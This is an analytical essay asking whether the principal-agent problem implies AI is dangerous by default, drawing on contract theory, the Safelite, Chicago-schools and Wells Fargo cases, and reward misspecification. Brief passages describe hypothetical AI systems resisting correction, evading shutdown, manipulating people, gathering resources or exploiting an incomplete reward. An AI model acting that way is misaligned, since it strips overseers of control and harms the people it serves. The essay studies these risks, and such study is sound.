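# Does the principal-agent problem give a reason to expect AI to be dangerous by default?

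## The argument and its terms

In economics and political science, the principal-agent problem concerns what happens when one person or body, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who has some discretion over how to do it. Shareholders delegate to managers in this way, and voters to politicians. The agent usually knows things about the work that the principal does not, and may want different things, so the principal rarely gets exactly what she hoped for. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling 1976), the most cited treatment, defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions.

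Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted the framework because people now delegate to AI systems too. Some argue that AI will be dangerous by default, meaning that it is likely to cause severe harm unless someone specifically tries to prevent it. "Default" may mean no safety work at all, or only the work that developers would do anyway to sell a product. The argument conflates several claims that need separate support, and its key phrase, the gap between "stated and actual goals", has two meanings.

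### Three goals and two gaps

A manager tells her assistant to reduce customer complaints. The assistant moves the complaint form from the shop's front page to a help page that few customers open. Complaints halve within a month, but the customers are no happier, and the manager now hears less about what is wrong.

The manager's *intended goal* is what she actually wants, including what she has not said. She wants fewer customers to have something to complain about, and she wants those who do to be able to reach her. Her *stated goal* is the one in her instruction, fewer complaints. The *pursued goal* is whatever the assistant's behaviour aims at, whether the assistant is a person or an AI system. For an AI system, the stated goal can be an instruction like the manager's or a reward function, the formula developers use to score the system's behaviour during training. Saying that a system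 pursues a goal need not imply that it wants anything. Benjamin Todd (2026), in an essay on AI alignment, gives the example of a chess program, which has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make winning more likely.

The difference between the intended goal and the stated goal is the *specification gap*. On the simplest reading of the example, this gap explains all of the trouble, because the assistant pursued exactly what the manager asked for and she had asked for the wrong thing. The difference between the stated goal and the pursued goal is the *motivation gap*. Suppose the manager now tells the assistant in writing to fix the faults behind the complaints and leave the form alone. If the assistant still moves the form, better wording will not help. A human assistant might move it because he wants quieter afternoons. An AI system might move it because it learnt to lower the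 complaint count, having been trained only on cases where a lower count went with better service.

A buried form looks the same from outside whether the instructions left out something the principal wanted or the agent had a different goal. The phrase "stated versus actual goals" covers both cases, since "actual" can describe what the principal really wants or what the agent is really pursuing. The ambiguity matters because showing that instructions are always incomplete establishes a specification gap, but not that AI systems aim at something other than their instructions.

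Alignment researchers call the specification gap outer misalignment and the motivation gap, in a trained system, inner misalignment. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, keep the two apart with some care. On their account developers first fail to put their intent fully into a formal objective. Training then fails to produce a model that satisfies even that objective, and the shortfall has three parts:

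- approximation error, because a model of finite size cannot represent every possible solution;
- estimation error, because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet;
- optimisation error, because the training process stops before it finds the best fit.

Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained model almost surely does not satisfy its objective exactly. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the model has a different goal. A spam filter that misfiles one email in a thousand falls short of its objective without aiming at anything else. Of the three errors, estimation error bears most directly on goals, since a finite sample can leave open which of several goals the system has picked up.

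The intended goal may itself be unclear or incoherent. *Building less-flawed metrics*, a study of why performance measures fail, lists confusion about the goal among the causes and describes outright incoherence as worse. There may also be several principals. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that developers, users and the people a system affects often want different things, so a system can be aligned for one group and misaligned for another. It is simplest to begin with a single principal who has a clear and coherent goal, because if delegation goes wrong even for her, confusion and disagreement are unlikely to improve it.

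### What the principal loses

The number of complaints is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. Principals use proxies because they cannot measure the intended goal directly, or soon enough to act on it.

*Agency loss* is the value a principal loses compared with having a perfectly faithful agent of the same ability. *Agency rent* is what the agent gains from the relationship beyond the least it would have accepted. These are different quantities, though people often treat them as one. A worked example in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) can be used to show the difference.

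An employer hires a miner and cannot see how hard he works, a situation that economists call moral hazard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. On a flat wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks, and the employer can expect a find worth $1,000 on average. A miner who worked hard anyway would have brought in $1,500 on average. The employer's agency loss is the $500 difference, less any extra pay the harder work would have required. The miner is paid the lowest wage he will accept, so he collects no rent, which is pay above that minimum.

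Now the employer promises the miner $100 for a good find. He works hard, and she can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus, which costs her $67 on average. Any part of the $67 above the cost of his effort is rent, and that rent is her only remaining loss.

A principal can lose a great deal to an agent who gains nothing. Agency rent also leaves out what the agent later does with its gains. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) give the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal. Agency rent doesn't include that harm. Agency loss is a better starting point for a question about danger, but it covers only harm to the principal, not harm to everybody else.

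### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument looks like this:

1. When people delegate, the intended, stated and pursued goals generally come apart, and the gaps are hard to remove.
2. The causes of these gaps also operate when the agent is a trained AI system.
3. Greater capability raises the harm that a given gap can do.
4. The restraints that keep agency losses among humans tolerable do not carry over to AI unless someone builds them.
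5. Therefore AI is dangerous unless someone makes a specific effort to prevent it.

Jensen and Meckling stated premise 1 broadly, writing that the problem exists "in all organizations and in all cooperative efforts" and counting the co-authoring of their own paper as an instance. A principal can pay to monitor the agent, and the agent can spend resources on guarantees of good conduct, which they called bonding. But they argued that neither can generally secure perfect decisions at no cost. Some divergence remains after sensible spending on both, and they called its cost the residual loss. "Hard to remove" in premise 1 therefore means that removing the divergence completely costs more than it is worth, which leaves open whether the residual loss is large or small.

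Premise 2 extends the claim to machines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do this for the specification gap in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which compares the alignment problem with incomplete contracts, agreements that do not cover every circumstance. The usual argument for the motivation gap is based on how developers train AI systems. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* argues that training adjusts a system according to its external behaviour, and that many different goals would produce the same behaviour, so a system trained this way will by default pursue goals nobody intended.

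### From misalignment to danger

If premises 1 and 2 are both true, it follows only that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, as employees, contractors and elected officials are. The assistant that buried the complaint form, for example, caused a nuisance, but nobody would call it dangerous.

Firms and governments are full of such nuisances and still function. Jensen and Meckling ended their paper by saying that agency costs are as real as any other costs, but that the corporation has nonetheless "survived the market test" against the alternatives (the passage is reprinted in Athenarium's *The essence of the firm*). In political science, *Representation or abdication?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 2000) rejected some scholars' conclusion that conflicting interests and missing information turn delegation into abdication, and looked to the institutions that help citizens delegate successfully.

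It can even be sensible to choose the less faithful agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models a principal who weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach, meaning what it can do that she cannot. The paper finds that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned agent can be rational if the agent is enough better at the work. But when their values differ, being willing to delegate any problem at all requires near-perfect alignment. This explains why people rightly tolerate misaligned agents, and it suggests that the tolerable amount of misalignment shrinks as the range of delegated work grows.

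Danger has to come from premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 concerns what an agent can do with a gap of fixed size. If the assistant also controls the shop's telephone lines, customer accounts and legal correspondence, the count can fall because callers never get through, or because customers who complain lose their accounts or receive threatening letters, even though the manager's instruction is the same. LaCroix's scaling hypothesis is a different claim, that alignment itself becomes harder to achieve as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. If he is right, the gaps also widen, but premise 3 does not depend on this.

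As stated, premise 3 is too weak to support the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so people who do twice as much through their agents get about twice the value and lose about twice as much. If so, more capable agents do more harm in absolute terms, but their principals are still better off. The argument works only if the harm grows faster than the benefits or the principal cannot recover from it.

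The usual candidate is what AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Survival and resources help with almost any long-term goal, so a system good at pursuing such goals may come to protect itself and gather resources, whatever it was meant to achieve. Todd gives this as one of four reasons to think AI will not do what people want by default. For Maier and colleagues, it is how an ordinary gap leads to loss of control, because a system pursuing the wrong goal would also have reason to resist correction.

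Premise 4 concerns what constrains the agent. Company managers face many constraints, and economists have disagreed about which matters most. Ma (2025), in a working paper on corporate governance, recounts that Berle and Means relied on the law, Jensen and Meckling on financial incentives, and Jensen, ten years later, on debt and the threat of takeover. The assistant who buries the form faces similar constraints on a smaller scale, since a regular customer may mention it and the manager can dismiss the assistant. Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson on this point in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He argued that human agents do betray their principals to the utmost when they can get away with it, so the modest losses in the economic literature depend on institutions or rivals that stop them. He treats whether those institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI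 systems as a separate question.

The argument needs premises 3 and 4 together. A surgeon can do enormous harm, but patients are mostly safe because training, colleagues and courts constrain surgeons. A weak system can do little harm even if nobody supervises it. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow by logic alone, because each premise is a matter of degree and its wording does not specify the degree. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which sets out the premises of a related argument, describes the matter as a quantitative question about how much poorly motivated AI there is, how far its goals differ from human ones, and how easily it can cause destruction.

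### Resemblance or common cause

There are two ways to get from human agents to artificial ones, and different objections tell against each.

One version of the argument is an analogy. AI systems resemble employees in that they take instructions, have discretion, and know things their principals do not. Employees drift from their instructions, so AI systems probably will too. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) makes this comparison, describing moral hazard in human work and concluding that AI is subject to similar issues. But it gives different reasons for the two cases. Human workers slacken because they make the effort while someone else gets the reward, whereas the problem with AI is the difficulty of fully communicating human goals to the system. The comparison therefore shows only a similarity in outcome. Every relevant difference between employees and AI systems weakens the analogy, and there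 are many. LaCroix names a large one, which is that human agents arrive with their own values, while an AI system's objectives come from the people who build it.

The other way is to name a mechanism and show that it operates in both cases. For example, no instruction or measure captures everything a principal cares about, whether the agent is a person or an AI system. The fact that AI systems draw no salary and never tire doesn't weaken this argument from shared cause, because it has no bearing on the mechanism. Evidence that the mechanism is missing or weak in AI would weaken the argument. Such evidence might show that these systems reliably fill in what an instruction leaves out, or that developers can inspect a system's aims in a way no employer can inspect an employee's.

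The shared cause is much more convincing for the specification gap than for the motivation gap. The manager's sentence about complaints is equally incomplete whether a person or a machine reads it. But the motivation gap arises in people because they bring their own interests to work, while in trained systems it may arise because they learn the wrong lesson from limited data. Economists have studied the first cause extensively and the second very little, so any case that AI systems have a motivation gap has to come from the study of machine learning.

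The analogy between AI and human agents can also be used to argue that the harm from AI will be limited. Hanson expects modest losses because the agency literature covers a vast range of agents and finds limited losses, and he thinks the burden of argument should fall on those who think AI is radically different. Someone who uses the behaviour of employees as evidence that AI will stray from its instructions, but drops the comparison when estimating how much harm will result, needs to explain why it holds for the first purpose and fails for the second.

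## Why stated and actual goals differ when people delegate

Premise 1 is that goals differ when people delegate and that the gaps are hard to remove. Economists have studied this claim since the 1970s and found that it holds only under some conditions. In some cases, a contract can remove the principal's loss completely, even though she and her agent want different things and she cannot watch him. In others, even the best possible contract leaves her well short of what she wanted.

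### When the principal cannot see the work

Suppose an agent understands his instructions perfectly but dislikes the work. The project is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds nine times in ten if the agent makes an effort and five times in ten if he doesn't. He would need to be paid 10 to make up for the effort, including the tiredness, the boredom and whatever he would rather have been doing. He has no savings, so his pay can't fall below zero, and he will accept any job that leaves him no worse off than refusing it.

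If the principal can see whether the agent works, she pays him 10 only if he does. The project then brings in 90 on average, and she keeps 80. She would get 50 if he were idle, so she is better off paying him to work.

Now suppose the principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so she has to tie the agent's pay to success. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it raises his expected pay by 0.4 times the bonus. He works only if that covers his cost of 10, which requires a bonus of at least 25. With a bonus of 25 and a project that succeeds nine times in ten, he earns 22.5 on average. Subtracting the cost of his effort leaves him a rent of 12.5, and the principal nets 67.5.

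Her agency loss of 12.5 all goes to the agent. Together they still gain 80, so no value is wasted. That changes if the project is smaller. When success is worth 40, effort adds 16 to the expected value and costs 10, so a principal who could observe the effort would pay for it and net 26. A principal who can't observe it would have to pay the agent an expected 22.5 out of 36 to get the same effort, leaving her 13.5. She does better to pay nothing and accept the expected 20 that an idle agent brings in. The worthwhile effort is then never made, which leaves her 6 worse off than if she could observe it and the agent no better off.

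If the agent in the example of the project worth 100 has some savings and is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average income, the principal can charge him 12.5 up front for the job and leave the bonus at 25. He still works, because he pays the fee either way. His expected bonus of 22.5 exactly covers the fee and his effort, and the principal nets 80. This removes her loss, even though she still cannot see what he does. She could go further and sell him the whole project for 80, letting him keep whatever it earns. Economists call an agent who does this the residual claimant, and a taxi driver who rents his cab by the day is close to being one.

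The remedy fails if the agent cannot pay the 12.5, a problem called limited liability. It also becomes expensive for the principal if the agent dislikes risk. Counting his effort, the deal leaves him 2.5 ahead after a success and 22.5 behind after a failure. This averages zero, but most people would want to be paid for taking the risk. If he wants 3, the principal has to lower the fee to 9.5 and nets 77.

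Hidden information is another obstacle. Suppose effort costs some agents 4 and others 10, and the principal cannot tell which are which. If she charges a fee of 12.5, the low-cost agents keep 6 each. If she raises the fee to 18.5 to recover that 6, the high-cost agents turn the job down. She therefore has to let the low-cost agents keep the 6 as long as she wants both kinds to accept and to work.

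So different interests and hidden effort do not by themselves make a principal worse off. Agency loss depends on other facts about the agent, such as his savings, his fear of risk and what he alone knows. (Writers on AI dispute whether a cleverer agent extracts more, and the answer depends partly on which of these facts its cleverness changes.) The example also favors the principal, because success was exactly what she wanted and everybody could see whether it had happened.

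### When she can measure only part of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) drops that assumption. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing, which the tests did not cover, and argued for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive conditions under which a fixed wage is better.

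An agent in the model divides his effort among several tasks. The principal has a measure of some of them, usually with some error, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. With a single task, the best commission is

value of a little more effort ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more tiresome, and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure. A perfect measure has no error, so the commission equals the full value of the work. Noise or fear of risk pulls it down.

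If the agent also has a second task that the principal values but cannot measure at all, the top line of the formula becomes the value of a little more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 to a school and an hour on creative thinking is worth 15. If each extra hour of basic skills takes half an hour from creative thinking, the school should reward the extra hour as if it were worth 2.5. If it takes forty minutes, the right commission is zero. If it takes more than that, the school should discourage extra work on basic skills, even though such work is valuable and the test might measure it perfectly. If doing one task instead makes the other easier, the best commission is higher than it would otherwise be.

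Holmstrom and Milgrom also model a builder working on somebody's home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her. The builder takes some pleasure in his work, so he will put in reasonable hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to focus entirely on finishing on time. With a flat fee, he divides his time as she asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the flat fee is the best contract of this form, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

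The conclusion that the best bonus is zero depends on two strong assumptions. An hour on one part of the job substitutes perfectly for an hour on another, and the builder has no preference between them. With milder assumptions, the best bonus may be small instead of zero. The example still matters for premise 1. The homeowner's stated goal leaves out just as much under the flat fee as under the bonus, but this specification gap does little harm under the flat fee because the builder has no reason to exploit it and is willing to be guided by what she wants. Writers on AI have since adopted the model, and much of what it implies about AI depends on whether they can assume that an AI would be similarly willing.

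A performance measure can also misdirect effort when the agent has only one task. George Baker's 1992 paper considers an agent who knows more than the principal about the circumstances he is working in. His effort always raises the measure, but not in proportion to the value it creates, so he works hardest when effort raises the measure most, even if it would create more value at other times.

A lift engineer who earns a fee for each call he closes can see on arrival whether a fault needs a two-minute reset or a day's work. When it needs the day's work, doing it earns him the same fee as a reset, so he resets the lift and leaves. Closed calls and working lifts may still rise and fall together over a year, which would make the measure look sound. But the employer needs a measure that rises most where extra effort is worth most, and a strong correlation between the two totals cannot show that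 she has one.

Selling the agent the whole project no longer helps, because someone would have to observe the full value of the work and transfer it to the agent. A school, for example, cannot transfer to a teacher the value of a pupil's curiosity twenty years later. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit this point to Baker. Agency loss can therefore persist even when the agent is wealthy and willing to bear risk.

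An employer can address the problem without better measures. One way is to restrict whatever competes with a task instead of rewarding the task itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that restrictions make most sense where performance is hard to judge. On their account, an office has good reason to let a salesman on commission run personal errands during working hours but forbid a clerk on a fixed wage from doing so. Another way is to split the job, so that one person does the easily measured work for a commission and someone else does the rest for a salary.

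Fast food offers some support for this. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King ran about 30 percent of their restaurants themselves at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales, in effect earning a commission of at least 90 percent, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so will look after it, while a salaried manager given a 90 percent commission would run it down.

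### Contracts with holes

A contract, like a performance measure, is a kind of stated goal. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Holmstrom, explained why contracts are always incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything that might happen, and they may be unable to agree on wording for what they do foresee. A court may also be unable to tell whether a term was met. A homeowner and her builder may both know that the plastering is careless, but a clause requiring careful plastering is of little use if no judge can tell the difference afterwards.

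Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore, argued that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of the asset involved decides how it is used. A contract can give someone else particular rights to use a van or a building, but the owner keeps all the rights not specified in the contract. Economists call these residual control rights.

When a contract leaves a decision open, it matters a good deal who has the right to make it. Suppose a shop hires a driver to deliver around town, under a contract that doesn't mention the next town. The manager could spend 30 on advertising there and bring in 50 of extra profit before that cost. If the driver owns the van, he can refuse to make the new deliveries unless she shares the money. By then she has already paid for the advertising, and an equal split would give her 25, less than she spent. She expects this and doesn't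 advertise, so they lose a net gain of 20. She could try to agree on terms with him beforehand, but that would work only if they could describe the new work well enough to hold each other to it.

If the shop owns the van, she can send any driver and keep the whole 50, so she advertises. But the driver has less reason to look after the van or improve it, because she can replace him and keep the benefit of his work. The contract still has a gap, and ownership only determines whose investments suffer from it.

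The loss here comes from people sensibly declining to do things because they cannot rely on what happens later. It would be easy to miss, because nobody breaks a promise or shirks. Incomplete contracts are therefore very strong evidence that the specification gap exists, but they are little evidence of how badly an agent will behave when a contract doesn't cover a situation.

Economists disagree about how much gaps in contracts and poor measurement each shape the way firms organise themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on firms selling electronic components, many of which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Most of the variables that rival theories emphasise, such as the specific training a job required, had no significant effect.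 The research covers one industry and relies on managers' own reports of difficulty, but it suggests that measurement matters at least as much as gaps in contracts, the more famous explanation.

### Three employers

The theory predicts that stronger incentives will help where an employer can measure everything important and backfire where she cannot. Three well-documented cases fit this prediction, with some complications.

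Until January 1994 Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, paid its installers by the hour. Over the next year and a half it moved them to a piece rate of about $20 a window and guaranteed roughly $11 an hour to anyone who would have earned less. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used the company's computer records to follow 3,707 installers for 19 months. Most of them worked under both systems, so he could compare the same person before and after the change.

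Average output, adjusted for month and year, rose by 36 percent. A given worker's output rose by 20 percent, and Lazear attributes the rest to faster workers joining or staying. A given worker's pay rose by 9.6 percent, so worker and firm shared the gain about equally. The published version (Lazear 2000) puts the overall rise at 44 percent. Much of the discrepancy is probably because the earlier paper reports a difference of 0.36 in logarithms as 36 percent, when it corresponds to about 43 percent.

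New managers had recently taken over at Safelite, and some of the improvement could have come from other changes they made. The gradual changeover helps separate those changes from the effect of piece rates, because Lazear could compare installers on the two pay systems in the same month. He also found that the effect grew the longer installers had been on piece rates, which is evidence against the idea that they worked harder only because the system was new.

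The installers avoided rushed, bad work because a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and Safelite knew who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass. Under another arrangement, the firm gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen colleague, who knew whose fault it was. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Safelite could measure both tasks, quantity and quality. Lazear concludes only that the method of payment matters a great deal and that piece rates are not always the best one.

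Chicago judged its schools by a much poorer measure. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and threatened to close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers and administrators who responded by altering the answer sheets. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave between 1993 and 2000, in more than 40,000 classes.

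Jacob and Levitt looked for classes that showed two signs of cheating. The first was a sharp rise in scores followed by a fall the next year, since pupils would have kept the gains if they had really learned the material. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as a block of identical responses from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In most classes the two signs were largely unrelated, but large jumps in scores were much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating, and estimate that cheating occurred in 4 to 5 percent of classes a year.

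They were able to test this inference in spring 2002, when the city let them retest more than 100 classes under supervision a few weeks after the ordinary exam. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, about twice the city average. On the retest, these classes lost 16.2 of those points. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns, which they took to have good teachers, scored slightly higher in reading on the retest.

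The estimate is probably too low. To test their method, Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half of the pupils in a class, and the method detected this less than 60 percent of the time. They also did not count subtler forms of cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

Cheating rose after 1996 in low-scoring classes, which the new rules threatened most, but not in average or better ones. In a class one standard deviation below the mean, each of the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, against a base rate of 1.1 percent. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat alone was enough. Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat, and cheating was 65 percent less common in classes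 that mixed two grades, where the teacher would have had to work through two different answer keys.

The teachers knew that the city wanted children to learn to read and do arithmetic, so they would have learned nothing new from a rewording of the goal. But the city had tied consequences to test scores, which the teachers could raise by changing students' answers.

The retail division of Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set each branch targets for how many products, such as current accounts and credit cards, it sold to customers. The bank wanted customers to do more of their banking there. Staff under pressure to meet these targets sold customers accounts they did not need, and some opened accounts without asking. The bank's own analysis, described in a consent order from the American consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2016), found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have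 authorised. Staff also applied for 565,443 credit cards without customers' knowledge or consent, according to PYMNTS's *Comptroller Sanctions Wells Fargo; CFPB Fines It $100 Million*.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, shows that the share of new accounts receiving a real deposit fell from around 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, as sales targets became harder to meet. The share recovered as the bank moderated its targets and investigated more, and passed 95 percent in 2016. Even these figures may be too high, because some employees gamed the deposit check as well as the sales targets, moving customers' money from existing accounts into the new ones to make them look genuine.

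Employees who broke the rules most often blamed pressure from their managers, some of whom called several times a day to ask about sales. Commission was not the main cause. Regional leaders complained for years that the targets were producing accounts nobody used. The heads of the division tolerated these accounts because they feared that stricter standards would also reduce good sales. They chose a goal they could count over one they could not, and they knew roughly what they were giving up.

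The directors were investigating a failure that happened under their own oversight, so their account of what the board knew and when deserves some caution. But the trend in deposits and the eventual remedy both suggest that the sales targets caused the failure. In September 2016 the bank announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches, which is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies it should do.

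### How large the losses were

At Safelite, installers on hourly wages fitted about a sixth fewer windows than the same people later did on piece rates. The firm lost less than a sixth because it would have had to pay more for the extra work. In Chicago, the damage included false information about schools, and children moved up a grade without the skills their scores indicated. Nobody has estimated the cost of either.

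Wells Fargo shows why it matters whose loss we count. Unauthorised deposit accounts cost customers about $2 million in fees and unauthorised credit cards about $400,000, not counting the time and worry of resolving the problems. The bank lost far more. It dismissed about 5,300 employees. The CFPB (2016) lists penalties totalling $185 million from three authorities. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*). Nearly all of the bank's financial loss came from action by public authorities. If nobody had found out, the bank might have believed that the sales targets were working.

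These failures were serious, but each organisation carried on, which is consistent with Hanson's view that agency losses among people tend to be modest. This is weak evidence, though, since we know about these cases only because someone could measure the loss. Safelite already had a computer system that tracked every window, and Chicago kept every answer to every question. The multitask model predicts losses that would leave no comparable record, such as when teachers stop encouraging curiosity.

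### What kept them down

Human agents work under many restraints besides their contracts. Some of these restraints weaken as the chance of being caught falls.

Employers can dismiss people, dock their pay or make them redo the work. This worked well at Safelite, where mistakes showed up quickly and could be traced to one person. But it worked badly at Wells Fargo, which dismissed thousands of employees and kept the targets that had driven them to cheat. The dismissals may have delayed the remedy, since they let senior managers go on thinking that the problem was a few dishonest employees.

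Courts and regulators can impose much larger penalties, and courts fill gaps in contracts by deciding what the parties must have meant. But they are slow and need proof. Complaints and dismissals over sales practices at the bank peaked at the end of 2013, and the first large settlements came almost three years later. Reputation can work faster. The 2013 peak coincided with a newspaper article about the Los Angeles branches, and the bank began to take the problem more seriously afterwards. For individuals, reputation matters mainly if they expect to deal with the same people again, as Safelite's installers did with the colleagues who had to repair their mistakes.

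Competition can limit agency losses even when no one can identify who caused them, because a firm with high losses has higher costs and should eventually lose customers to its rivals. But this may be slow. Safelite's profits rose when it changed its pay system, which led Lazear to conclude that the old system had been a mistake, yet the firm had evidently survived with that system until new managers arrived.

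Professional norms are harder to assess. They restrain people when colleagues disapprove of bad work, and at Safelite co-workers pressed careless installers to improve or resign. But people can also learn to cheat at work. In Chicago, cheating in one class made cheating on the same test more likely in other classes at the school, and Jacob and Levitt think this may be because a principal or test coordinator organised it. At Wells Fargo, employees saw that the people with the highest sales won praise and promotion.

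The last restraint is the agent's own conscience, the only one that works when nobody is looking. The multitask model depends on something like it, since a flat fee is useless unless the agent will do a reasonable job without a bonus. In the Chicago data, most classes showed no sign of cheating, even though cheating was easy and Jacob and Levitt were the first to look for it systematically. Conscience surely restrained some of those teachers, but others had classes that were in no danger of failing, and some cheated in ways the method could not detect. The effect of opportunity suggests that conscience was not enough for at least a minority of teachers.

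The cases somewhat support Armstrong's view that institutions keep human agency losses modest, since misconduct grew where checks were weak and shrank where somebody strengthened them. But they don't settle the question. Wells Fargo eased its targets at about the same time as it stepped up its investigations, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Its safeguards also weren't independent of one another, because the risk, legal and personnel departments all deferred to the head of the retail division. She kept the number of dismissals from the board, and the directors learnt of the 5,300 dismissals from the bank's settlements with outside authorities.

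## Whether an AI system is an agent in the same sense

Premise 2 is that the causes of these gaps also operate when the agent is a trained AI system. Contract theory alone can't establish this, because its standard agent wants money, dislikes effort and can turn the job down, and none of that is clearly true of an AI system. But an AI system is like an employee in that somebody had to specify its task and left things out.

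### A reward function as a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a reward function as a contract that fixes what the agent gets for each action in each situation. A complete reward function would score every action correctly in every situation. Nobody writes one, for much the same reasons Hart gave for contracts. Designers can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes engineering time. Some qualities can't be rewarded by any known training method, much as some contract clauses can't be verified by any court. Designers may also release an unfinished reward function on purpose and plan to revise it, as businesses sign contracts they expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

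The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns reward for each box it carries across a room. The room it trained in was empty, but the room it works in has a vase of water in the way. The reward function doesn't account for vases, so the robot goes straight through it. A woman paid by the box would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. Law and shared norms add terms to her contract that neither party wrote.

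An incomplete reward function is less reason to expect danger than it seems. Contracts between people also leave many cases unspecified, and they mostly work because institutions outside the contract fill the gaps. An incomplete reward function is worse than an incomplete contract only if nothing similar fills its gaps.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose to build the missing part by having the system learn to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and count that condemnation against an action when it chooses what to do. They think programming in the norms of a particular community is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because whether it is acceptable to break the vase depends on too many circumstances. The boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the patients might consider the vase sacred. Fines and dismissal are hard to apply to a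 machine, but guilt and shame operate inside a person, and a penalty on predicted disapproval could play a similar role inside an AI. The system has to give the norms weight as well as know them, and a developer could achieve the second without the first.

### How employees and AI systems differ

Economists assume that an employee needs an incentive to serve her employer's interests because she arrives with interests of her own. A developer shapes an AI system's objectives, so the system's interests and the developer's seem aligned from the start. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this difference, but answer that a conflict appears as soon as the reward function departs from what people want, because the system then does well by its own measure at their expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic". The box robot is one example, and it has no hostility toward people. They distinguish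 these systems from "strongly strategic" ones, which could manipulate people or evade shutdown to protect their reward.

A language model's objectives also come only partly from its developers. They first train the model to predict an enormous quantity of text, and only afterwards reward it for being helpful or polite. By then it has picked up habits of reasoning and judgement from millions of writers. These habits aren't interests like an employee's, but the developers didn't choose each one.

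An AI system draws no wage, and reward in training isn't really pay. When an employer announces a bonus, the employee considers whether it is worth the effort, and she may go back to her old ways when it ends. Training involves no such decision. The algorithm scores what the model did and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and the new habits remain when the scoring stops. Some of the economics therefore has no obvious counterpart. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as accepting or rejecting a contract, but rejection there just means that training fails to produce the desired output. It is hard to say what agency rent would be for a system that can't decline the job. The developer also can't sell the project to the system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the equivalent would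 be to give it the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model applies better to AI, because it depends on what behavior the measure encourages, whether or not the incentive is money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to a self-driving car. Arriving quickly is easy to reward but making room for other drivers is not, so a strong reward for speed could make the car less courteous. A weaker reward for speed may therefore work better than the strongest one available.

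The ability to copy, inspect and retrain an AI system mostly favours the developer. A developer can put copies of a model through a thousand simulated crises, which a firm can't do with a prospective manager before hiring him. The drawback is that every copy has the same faults, whereas a firm with a thousand clerks may have a few honest ones who report the rest.

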